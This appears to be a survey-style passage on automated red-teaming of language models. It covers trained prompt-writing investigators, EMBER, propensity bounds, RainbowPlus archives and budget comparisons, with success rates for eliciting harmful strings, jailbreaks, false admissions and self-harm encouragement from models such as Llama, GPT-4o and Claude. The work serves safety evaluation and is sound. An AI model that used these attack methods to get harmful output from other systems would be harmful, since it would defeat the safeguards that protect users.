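The first stage works because getting a model's response to a prompt is much easier than finding a prompt that produces a given response. The investigator learns to write prompts on the right topic, but these prompts often fail to produce the exact string.

When the target is a rubric, Li and colleagues have one model write a response that satisfies it, and the investigator then looks for a prompt that produces that response. They tested this on rubrics based on ordinary conversations, with a second model judging how well each output fitted. The judge's typical probability for the wanted answer was 50%, slightly higher than for the original prompts. Training directly on the judge's score gave 32%, no better than the first stage alone.

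### "Repeat after me"

The second stage tends to converge on one strategy. For the string "most inexhaustible source of magic", some investigators learned to write "repeat after me" followed by the string. This works for almost any string, so training for success alone keeps reinforcing it. The training method for this stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), also uses a single weight to control both variety and fluency, so increasing variety also pulls the prompts towards ordinary text.

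The penalty separates the two. In each later round, the reward for a prompt is

log p(y | x) − λ log π_prev(x | y)

where π_prev is the average of the investigators from earlier rounds and λ = β₁ − β₂. Suppose the "repeat after me" prompt works 90% of the time and the opening of the quotation works 30% of the time. After the first round, the investigator writes the former half the time and the latter once in 1,000. With λ = 0.5, the rewards are 0.24 for "repeat after me" and 2.25 for the quotation, so the next round favours the quotation.

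Li and colleagues saw this kind of change. A later investigator wrote "Famous quote from JK. Rowling: Words are our", a prompt that the target string completes. For an encyclopaedia passage about red pandas, the first stage produced an article about a zoo's red panda, and DPO without a penalty produced a near copy of the passage. Later rounds produced a fact sheet on the animal's size and weight, and a news report about research on the species.

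They measured the effect on 4,096 strings that Llama 3.1 8B had written as continuations of web text. The scores are log-probabilities of the target string, so numbers closer to zero are better:

| Investigator | Average prompt | Best prompt per string | Variety (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| Round 1, no penalty | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Round 2 | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
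| Round 3 | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 |
| Round 4 | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 |
| All four rounds mixed | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

The mixture's average prompt is worse than round 1's, but its best prompt is better, which suggests that different strings need different strategies. An evaluator should use the mixture if they can try several prompts per string, and round 1 if they can try only one. In a longer run of nine rounds, most of the benefit came in the first four.

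### Success rates by task and model

The best-known result is an 85% hallucination rate. Li and colleagues took 3,600 wrong answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and looked for prompts that would make Llama 3.1 8B support them. A second set of 3,804 rubrics described disordered thoughts and behaviour from a psychiatric manual. The investigators wrote 25 prompts per rubric, and a rubric counted as a success if at least one prompt worked:

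| Investigator | Misconceptions | Disordered behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 81.7% | 75.5% |
| Round 1, no penalty | 83.7% | 80.6% |
| Round 2 | 84.9% | 80.5% |
| Round 3 | 84.4% | 80.9% |
| All three rounds mixed | 85.2% | 80.7% |

Most of the success came from the first stage, and the penalty added at most 1.5 points. With 25 tries, a success rate of 85.2% could mean that as few as 3.4% of individual prompts worked. All the baselines are investigators from the same training process, so the comparison doesn't show how many misconceptions the model would have supported if simply asked each TruthfulQA question 25 times.

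Using 25 prompts from each of the three rounds raised the misconception rate to 93%. Some of that gain must come from having 75 tries instead of 25.

Li and colleagues also tested 574 harmful strings and 50 harmful requests. They trained investigators on Llama 3.1 8B without the penalty, then sent the prompts to other models as well. The last column is for an investigator whose first stage used synthetic conversations instead of real ones:

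| Target model | Strings | Requests | Requests, synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8% | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, as system message | 10.6% | 28% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, as user message | 9.4% | 16% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.9% | 26% | 0% |

The first stage alone succeeded on 2.6% of the strings and 42% of the requests for Llama 3.1 8B, so later training mattered far more for these targets than for misconceptions. GCG, a gradient-based search that handles one target at a time, had reached 57% on strings and 56% on requests, but with an older Llama model and a different selection of test items. Another search method had reached 100% on the requests.

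A model wrote the 5,000 training targets as variations of the test targets, so the high scores on Llama are weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar targets. Success on Claude and GPT-4o also depended heavily on the first-stage data. Li and colleagues note that real conversations might include attacks written by people, which the investigator could have learned to imitate.

### What training costs and what access it needs

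An evaluator has to train the investigator model before getting the first prompt. For the harmful strings, the first stage of training used 110,163 responses from the target model. The second stage reached 99% success after four passes over 5,000 training strings. If the investigator wrote five prompts per string in each pass, as it did in the web-text experiment, the second stage added 100,000 probability calculations, bringing the total to about 210,000 model calls. Each experiment ran on a single machine with eight graphics chips.

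Whether the training is worthwhile depends on the number of targets. Suppose a separate search takes 2,000 queries per target, while a trained investigator needs 25. The investigator then uses fewer queries in total, including training, if there are at least 107 targets. For a single false admission, the testers would do better with hill climbing, unless they expect to test many other responses later.

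In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) spent about $50 on each investigator trained for one harmful request and about $200 on each one trained for eight. The eight-request investigators could also write prompts for 39 similar requests that weren't in their training, which brings the cost down to about $4 per request.

Training a smaller investigator can also take less compute. One with about a billion parameters succeeded on all the harmful strings and 84% of the harmful requests. Too many passes of DPO, however, made the investigators write gibberish.

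The methods also need different access to the target model. Hill climbing needs only outputs and their scores, while GCG needs the model's weights to calculate gradients. Li and colleagues' method needs the probability of a chosen string after each prompt. If a commercial model doesn't report token probabilities, an evaluator has to train the investigator on an open model and hope that its prompts transfer. In Li and colleagues' tests, the prompts transferred much better to a larger Llama model than to models from other companies.

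### Archives of different kinds of prompt

The penalty discourages an investigator from repeating its earlier prompts, but new wording doesn't necessarily reveal a new kind of failure. On the harmful strings, entropy rose from 0.107 in round 1 to 1.697 in round 4. Yet the example prompts that Li and colleagues print from all four rounds contain the target string word for word, so the number of kinds of failure found may have hardly changed.

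In *quality-diversity search*, the evaluator defines the kinds of prompt in advance and makes a grid, called an *archive*, with one cell for each kind. The search keeps the best prompt it finds for each cell, so it keeps a weak prompt if that cell is empty, even if other cells contain much stronger ones.

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) sorts safety-test prompts into an archive whose cells each combine a category of risk with a style of request. In each of 1,000 rounds, the program picks a stored prompt and a random cell, and a small language model writes new versions of the prompt to fit that cell. The program removes versions that are too similar to the original and sends the rest to the target model. A judge model estimates the probability that each response is unsafe, and the program keeps every prompt whose response scores above 0.6.

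An earlier method, Rainbow, keeps only one prompt per cell. On Ministral 8B, a small open model, RainbowPlus produced 10,418 different prompts and Rainbow produced 100. That difference comes mostly from how many prompts each archive can hold, so it doesn't mean RainbowPlus found 100 times as many kinds of failure.

RainbowPlus's prompts were also more effective. On Llama 3.1 8B, 70% to 76% of them produced unsafe responses, depending on the starting data, compared with 36% to 47% of Rainbow's. When Dang and colleagues kept only the median prompt in each RainbowPlus cell, the rate was still 70% to 80%, so the larger number of prompts doesn't explain the higher success rate. In a separate test on 12 models, RainbowPlus averaged an 81.1% success rate, 3.9 points above the best competing method, and took 1.45 hours instead of 13.50.

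An archive can still overstate coverage. RainbowPlus files each prompt under the rewriting model's target cell without checking that the prompt belongs there. Its diversity score of about 0.84 measures how few words the prompts share, and it distinguishes kinds of failure no better than entropy does.

In the missing-file example, the testers could make separate cells for angry accusations, ambiguous computer logs and users who claim that the assistant has already confessed. Five hundred successful angry accusations would then fill only one of the three cells. But the archive has no cell for a kind of prompt that nobody thought of, whereas an investigator with a penalty might find such a prompt.

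The testers can also group the prompts after the search. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) searched six open-weight models for strange or harmful behaviour and clustered similar prompts. This reduced more than 175,000 transcripts to about 1,300 patterns. The number of patterns indicates coverage much better than the number of transcripts, but it still depends on how the clustering program measures similarity, so people should check a sample of the patterns.

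### Propensity bounds for very rare behaviour

When the target is an exact string, the evaluator can calculate its probability directly, so the investigator gets a useful training signal even if that probability is one in a billion. With a rubric that scores sampled outputs, if a behaviour occurs once in a million outputs, nearly every prompt scores zero and the scores don't distinguish better prompts from worse ones.

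Transluce, a non-profit research lab, introduced the *propensity bound* in June 2025 to solve this problem. It is a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's responses meet a written description (3Blue1Brown, *3b1b Talent*). To get a smoother reward, Transluce samples from a separate *proposal model* that readily shows the behaviour, and the reward accounts for how likely the target model was to write the same response (Schwettmann, 2025, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*).

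In its simplest form, the bound follows in two steps. Let s(y) be the score of response y, between 0 and 1, and let q(y | x) be the probability that the proposal model writes it. By importance sampling, the target model's average score is

E_p[s(y)] = E_q[s(y) · p(y | x) / q(y | x)]

The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so

log E_p[s(y)] ≥ E_q[log s(y) + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)]

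The right-hand side is the bound. It can tell two prompts apart even if the target model never shows the behaviour in any sample.

Suppose the assistant gives the false admission once in a million outputs after one prompt and once in 100,000 after another. With 64 samples each, both prompts would almost certainly score zero. The testers therefore use a proposal model that always gives the admission, using each of two wordings half the time. After the first prompt, the assistant's probabilities for these wordings are 0.8 in a million and 0.2 in a million. The bound comes to 0.8 in a million, close to the true rate of one in a million. If both wordings are ten times as likely after the second prompt, its bound is ten times as high, and the investigator learns to prefer the second prompt.

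The bound is less useful if the proposal model writes confessions in words that the target model would rarely use. Suppose 1% of the target model's outputs contain "I may have deleted it by mistake", but the proposal model always writes "I deleted the file", which appears in one in a billion of the target model's outputs. The bound is then one in a billion. A low bound therefore doesn't show that the behaviour is rare, although a high bound is evidence that it occurs.

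Transluce used the method on open-weight Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models, all now older generations. 3Blue1Brown reports that the investigators found previously unknown behaviour, including models encouraging self-harm in response to prompts that seemed ordinary.

Burzyński and colleagues got mixed results when they tested propensity bounds on harmful requests. With a separate investigator for each request, the success rate was close to zero in 11 of 12 combinations of request and target model. In many of the failed runs, the investigator itself kept refusing to write the prompts, so a better reward couldn't help much because there were no real attempts to score.

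The same reward worked well when one investigator trained on eight requests. On the 39 unseen requests, a single prompt succeeded 60.0% of the time on Gemma 4 31B, compared with 7.0% when the investigator trained on the target model's ordinary scores. On gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the rates were 62.8% and 56.4%. The bound adds much less when the ordinary scores already provide enough successes. Burzyński and colleagues suggest that the easier requests in a mixed set may help an investigator learn the harder ones.

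### Prompts that dictate the answer

A "repeat after me" prompt for a harmless string shows only that the model follows instructions. The Rowling prompt gets the same words from the model but is more informative, because a model that finishes the quotation correctly has probably memorised it.

Dictated answers are more informative when the model is supposed to refuse. If a model repeats a threat on request, its refusal training has a gap. This is a much smaller problem than threatening someone unprompted, so an evaluator should report the two separately. In the missing-file example, a dictated confession isn't a false admission, because the user knows they asked for those words.

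Rubrics don't remove the problem. One of Li and colleagues' successful prompts asks which visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke a bull. The model answers that the cape's movement provokes the bull but so does its colour, which is a real error that the question didn't contain. Another prompt is a first-person story by someone turning into a vampire after a bite, and the model continues the story. Both count as successes in the 85% hallucination rate, although the second could be ordinary fiction. The example prompts for disordered behaviour also include requests to rewrite a passage in the voice of someone who can't throw things away.

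A scorer given only the response can't distinguish these cases, so it should also get the prompt. The rubric can then require that the user didn't ask for the claim, supply it or set up a story in which it is true. Like other scorers, rubrics need checking against the search's outputs. Chowdhury and colleagues' first rubric for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as a match. They had people label what the search found and revised each rubric until its results consistently matched the labels.

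Another check is to change the claim in the prompt. If "Say: I deleted the file" becomes "Say: I renamed the file" and the assistant now admits to renaming it, the answer is coming from the prompt. A confession to deleting the file is much better evidence of a fault in the assistant when the prompt is an angry question about a missing file that doesn't mention deletion. In one of Chowdhury and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when asked an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. This example passes the check easily because nothing in the prompt mentioned Russian.

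## Static, offline and online search compared at measured budgets

Training an investigator takes thousands of queries, which an evaluator could instead spend on an existing benchmark or on prompts from an untrained model. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, measured how often each of these options succeeds and how many queries it takes. They sort search methods into three families:

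- *Static* methods use only prior knowledge. People or a language model write the prompts without any contact with the target model.
- *Offline* methods learn from the target model's replies to prompts that came from somewhere else, such as a log of users' conversations.
- *Online* methods send their own prompts to the target model and learn from the replies, so they are a form of adaptive search.

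### Three tasks and five target models

One of the tasks closely resembles the missing-file example. The target model has correctly answered a factual question, and the search continues the conversation as the user. A hit is a reply in which the model admits a mistake it did not make. The 73 questions come from MT-Bench-101, a benchmark of conversations released in February 2024.

In the preference task, the user has mentioned something like a shellfish allergy, and a hit is a later reply that ignores it. Huang and colleagues took 20 such conversations from another benchmark, MultiChallenge. The third task uses 574 harmful strings, and a hit is a reply that produces or endorses the harmful content.

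The main comparison covers Mistral 7B v0.3, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They are newer than MT-Bench-101 but now several generations old. Huang and colleagues used greedy decoding, cut replies off at 128 tokens and switched off Qwen3's reasoning, so the results may not carry over to models that reason before they answer.

One static method used the benchmarks' own user messages, and the other used messages from Qwen3-4B, a small model that was given instructions but not trained for the task. The offline method used a separate copy of Qwen3-4B for each target model, trained on 140,000 WildChat conversations, much as in the first stage of investigator training.

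### How EMBER learns

Their online method, EMBER, trains Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning:

1. Qwen3-4B reads the conversation so far and the goal, and writes 32 candidate messages.
2. The target model replies to each message, and a scorer gives each reply a reward r.
3. The program compares each reward with the average μ and standard deviation σ of the 32, giving the message an *advantage* A = (r − μ)/σ.
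4. Training makes messages with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

If four of the 32 messages succeed with a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, each success has an advantage of 2.65 and each failure has −0.38. The experiments used a variant of this formula. If all 32 fail, there is nothing to learn from, so a graded reward helps when successes are rare. The reward for false admissions was based on the log-probability of phrases such as "I made a mistake", which requires access to token probabilities. The reward for preferences was a second model's judgment of the text.

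In the two-turn version, Qwen3-4B writes a message, reads the target model's reply and writes another. Training adjusts only the text that Qwen3-4B wrote. Huang and colleagues added a penalty for repetition because Qwen3-4B otherwise tended to send the same message twice.

### The headline averages

The paper reports average success rates of 45%, 19% and 77% for online search on the three tasks, and less than 5% for static prompts on most tasks and models. These are the averages over the five target models:

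| Method | False admissions | Preferences | Harmful strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own messages (static) | 4.4% | 25.0% | not tested |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B (static) | 1.9% | 7.7% | 3.8% |
| Offline | 10.4% | 0% | 14.5% |
| EMBER, one turn | 41.8% | 14.6% | 76.8% |
| EMBER, two turns | 38.7% | 19.3% | 35.0% |
| Better EMBER version for each model | 45.1% | 19.3% | 77.0% |

The headline figures match the bottom row, which shows the result of the better version for each target model, chosen after the results were known. An evaluator who had to choose one version in advance would get 42%, 15% and 77% with one turn, or 39%, 19% and 35% with two.

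On preferences, the static benchmark did better than EMBER on average and on three of the five models. It succeeded 40% of the time on Mistral and Llama and 35% on the smallest Qwen3, compared with 20% to 25% for two-turn EMBER. On the two larger Qwen3 models, the benchmark succeeded 5% of the time and EMBER 13% and 16%. But each benchmark rate comes from only 20 conversations. The 95% interval is 19% to 64% for eight successes (40%) and 0.1% to 25% for one (5%), so none of the five differences is clear on its own.

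The harmful-string results depend on the definition of a hit. When any reply containing the string counted as a hit, one-turn EMBER averaged 94%, but some of those replies quoted the string to condemn it.

### Saturation

On false admissions, the benchmark's own messages succeeded 21% of the time on Mistral, once on one of the other four models, and never on the remaining three. Huang and colleagues call this *saturation*, meaning that newer models pass almost every item on the test but still have the fault it was meant to detect. Zero successes in 73 tries only puts the rate for those messages below about 4%, and doesn't limit the rate for other messages. On the three models where the benchmark's messages never succeeded, EMBER succeeded 35% to 52% of the time.

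Part of that gap comes from tone. Most of the benchmark's messages express mild doubt, such as asking whether the model is sure. On Qwen3-8B and Llama, EMBER learned to say outright that the model was wrong and to demand an admission, which a person could have thought of without search. Still, the untrained Qwen3-4B was told to make the model acknowledge a mistake and averaged only 1.9%.

A static test made from EMBER's messages could also go out of date. When Huang and colleagues tried each trained message writer on target models from other families, its success depended heavily on which model it had been trained against. The writer trained against Llama transferred best, and the one trained against Mistral transferred worst.

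### What the training cost

Huang and colleagues say online search takes "a few thousand queries". Their settings imply about 7,000 queries per target model for false admissions (73 questions, three passes and 32 messages per question in each pass), 1,900 for preferences and 18,400 for harmful strings. The true numbers may be lower because Huang and colleagues count only unique queries, but the two-turn version needs a second reply for each attempt.

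The offline method needed 10 to 100 times as much data as EMBER and had lower success rates on all three tasks. But one trained model can write prompts for any number of tasks, whereas EMBER, at 7,000 queries per task, would use 140,000 queries after 20 tasks. Huang and colleagues suggest that offline training could become efficient for an evaluator with more than 100 test objectives.

### Success per prompt and finding one example

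The success rate per prompt measures how reliably the final prompts work, not whether the target model ever gives the response. On false admissions, the untrained Qwen3-4B succeeded 1.4% to 2.7% of the time, depending on the target model. At those rates, 2,000 prompts would produce roughly 28 to 54 successes. The first would take 37 to 71 queries on average, so an evaluator who needs only one example would have it long before EMBER finished training.

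Those rates are rough, since they correspond to one or two hits in 73 prompts. But even at a hit rate of 0.3%, 2,000 prompts would have a 99.8% chance of producing at least one hit.

EMBER does better when the evaluator wants many hits. Suppose it uses 7,000 queries for training and then succeeds half the time, while untrained prompts succeed 2% of the time. Its total hits overtake theirs after about 290 more queries, even without counting any hits from its training. A high success rate per prompt also shows that a user who knows the right message could get the response almost whenever they wanted.

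Neither measure shows how many different questions a model can fail on. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) sampled a Qwen model's responses to about 5,700 safety prompts. When the number of samples per prompt increased from five to 150, the share of unsafe responses stayed at 7.5%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response rose from 771 to 1,554.

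### One pattern, more turns and a strategy first

EMBER tends to settle on whichever pattern works best. When Huang and colleagues examined its one-turn messages for false admissions, they found that all the messages for a given target model followed the same pattern, and this held for each of the three models. EMBER's 52% success rate on Qwen3-8B therefore represents one kind of failure, repeated across many questions. The offline method's prompts were more varied. Evaluators can counter EMBER's lack of variety with the penalties and archives described in the last section.

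The pattern works on new questions. In the main results, EMBER trained on the same 73 questions that Huang and colleagues used to test it, which would normally inflate its success rate. But when it trained on only one question, with the same total number of passes, it still succeeded on about 30% of the full set on average, though the result varied widely with the choice of question.

More turns made the search less efficient. In a separate test on Mistral, EMBER's success rate on false admissions fell as the number of turns rose from one to three, even though each attempt used more queries. In the main results, a second turn helped on all five models for preferences and on three of them for false admissions. On harmful strings, it cut the success rate by more than half on four of the five. Huang and colleagues suspect that with several turns, it is harder to tell during training which message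 earned the reward.

The biggest improvement came from having Qwen3-4B choose a strategy, such as "challenge the answer", before writing the message. The probability of a message x is then

P(x) = Σₛ P(s) · P(x | s)

where s is the strategy. A batch of 32 messages can then cover several approaches instead of 32 wordings of one.

On Mistral, choosing a strategy first raised the success rate on false admissions from about 40% to almost 80%. The main results for the same model and task average 58% over three runs, so the typical gain may be smaller. Success was below 10% when the instructions didn't state the goal. Adding examples of strategies made no further difference.

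### Adaptive search with equal budgets

Huang and colleagues gave the methods unequal budgets, because only the offline and online methods used queries for training. Several studies from 2026 gave every method the same budget, and adaptive search still often did better.

Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-as-Search*, tested assistants that answer questions about meetings. A hit is an answer that scores 3 or less out of 5 for either faithfulness to the transcript or completeness. Each method asked up to 200 questions per run, over 15 runs. The adaptive methods used earlier scores to decide which kinds of reasoning to test, such as remembering who said what:

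| Method | Hit rate | Tokens per hit | Minutes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, ten questions at a time | 7.1% | 2.1 million | 35 |
| Adaptive, one question at a time | 6.5% | 3.1 million | 153 |
| All questions written in advance | 4.5% | 3.9 million | 6 |
| Kinds of reasoning chosen at random | 2.9% | 5.3 million | 15 |

In the first round, the ten-at-a-time search did no better than the random search, but it then took a lead that grew as scores accumulated. The static set of questions, written in advance, produced about nine hits in six minutes, while the adaptive search took 35 minutes to find 14. An evaluator short of time might prefer the static set, although its hits were milder on average.

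*CART* (2026) also concludes that adaptive search can use a fixed budget more productively than replaying benchmark cases.

In *ProEval*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave each method 100 tries at finding questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash answers wrongly. Their search uses a Gaussian process to pick questions the model is likely to get wrong, and a second model then writes new questions similar to them. It found failures about two to five times as often as other ways of generating questions. Some of that lead comes from what the Gaussian process had already learned from other models' results.

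### When feedback doesn't help

Independent sampling can beat adaptive search by a wide margin. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave every method 120 attempts at each harmful request in a standard set. Independent sampling succeeded on 55.9% of the requests, averaged over 12 combinations of four target models and three ways of writing the first prompts. Two adaptive methods that show a prompt-writing model its earlier attempts and their scores succeeded on about 14% and 15%. One possible reason is that their new attempts stay close to the previous ones, so 120 attempts explore little more than a few would.

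The paper's own method, Red-TTT, updates the prompt-writing model's weights after each round and resets them for each request. It averaged 72.4% and beat independent sampling in all 12 combinations, by 9 to 23 points. In one combination, independent sampling would have needed about 17 times as many attempts to match it.

That lead depends on the details of the training method. In the same combination, sampling succeeded on 49% of requests and Red-TTT on 66%, but every change Hu and colleagues made to the method lowered Red-TTT's success rate to between 46% and 56%. The budget of 120 attempts also excludes the computation needed to update the weights.

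*Learning to Inject* (2026) compared a trained prompt writer with evolutionary search at the same budget. The two performed similarly on small open models, but the trained writer did much better on a harder target.

Some of what looks like learning from feedback may come from having more tries. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that returns a decision with a probability instead of text, and counted how often an edited input turned a correct decision into a wrong one. A single edit did so 13.1% of the time, and a full adaptive search 43.2% of the time. But the full search could use between 64 and 1,024 queries per question, depending on the method, and keep the best edit, so the gain doesn't show how much the feedback helped. *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that feedback isn't always needed. In its test, non-adaptive sampling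 achieved the best possible result with the same budget as an adaptive search.

The starting prompts can matter too. *Comparative Analysis of Automated Red Teaming in LLMs* (Martignago, Pagliuso Neto and Miers) ran three adaptive methods for 500 rounds each on 18 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. GPTFuzzer, which starts from 25 prompts written by people, succeeded on 15 requests. PAPILLON, which starts with none, succeeded on four, and a gradient-based method succeeded on one. The helper models cost 3 cents per successful request for GPTFuzzer and 68 cents for PAPILLON.

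However, that comparison favours GPTFuzzer, because for each request a separate judge model checked GPTFuzzer's successful prompts until it confirmed one, but checked only PAPILLON's best attempt. The comparison also covered only 18 requests and one target model, so the ranking might change with others.

### Equal queries at unequal cost

Two methods that use the same number of queries can need very different amounts of computation. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods on nine open models, allowing each method ten queries. One method picked at random from eight fixed ways of disguising a harmful request, another had a second model rewrite the prompt after each reply, and the third used gradients. After ten queries, rewriting had a higher success rate than random choice on three models, a lower rate on four, and the same rate on two.

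Random choice needed the least computation to reach a 50% success rate on all nine models. On Qwen3-4B, for example, it reached 50% with about a third less computation than rewriting, although rewriting succeeded on more requests after ten queries (98%, compared with 86% for random choice). The gradient method tests 128 candidates at every step. On one version of Tulu 3, an open model, it needed about 13 times as much computation as random choice to reach 50%.

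An adaptive search can also use too much computation on improving the prompt and too little on sampling replies. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, studied five existing methods that normally test the final prompt with one greedy reply. Moving some computation from improving the prompt to sampling more replies raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points with the same total computation, and matched the original rates with up to 100 times less.
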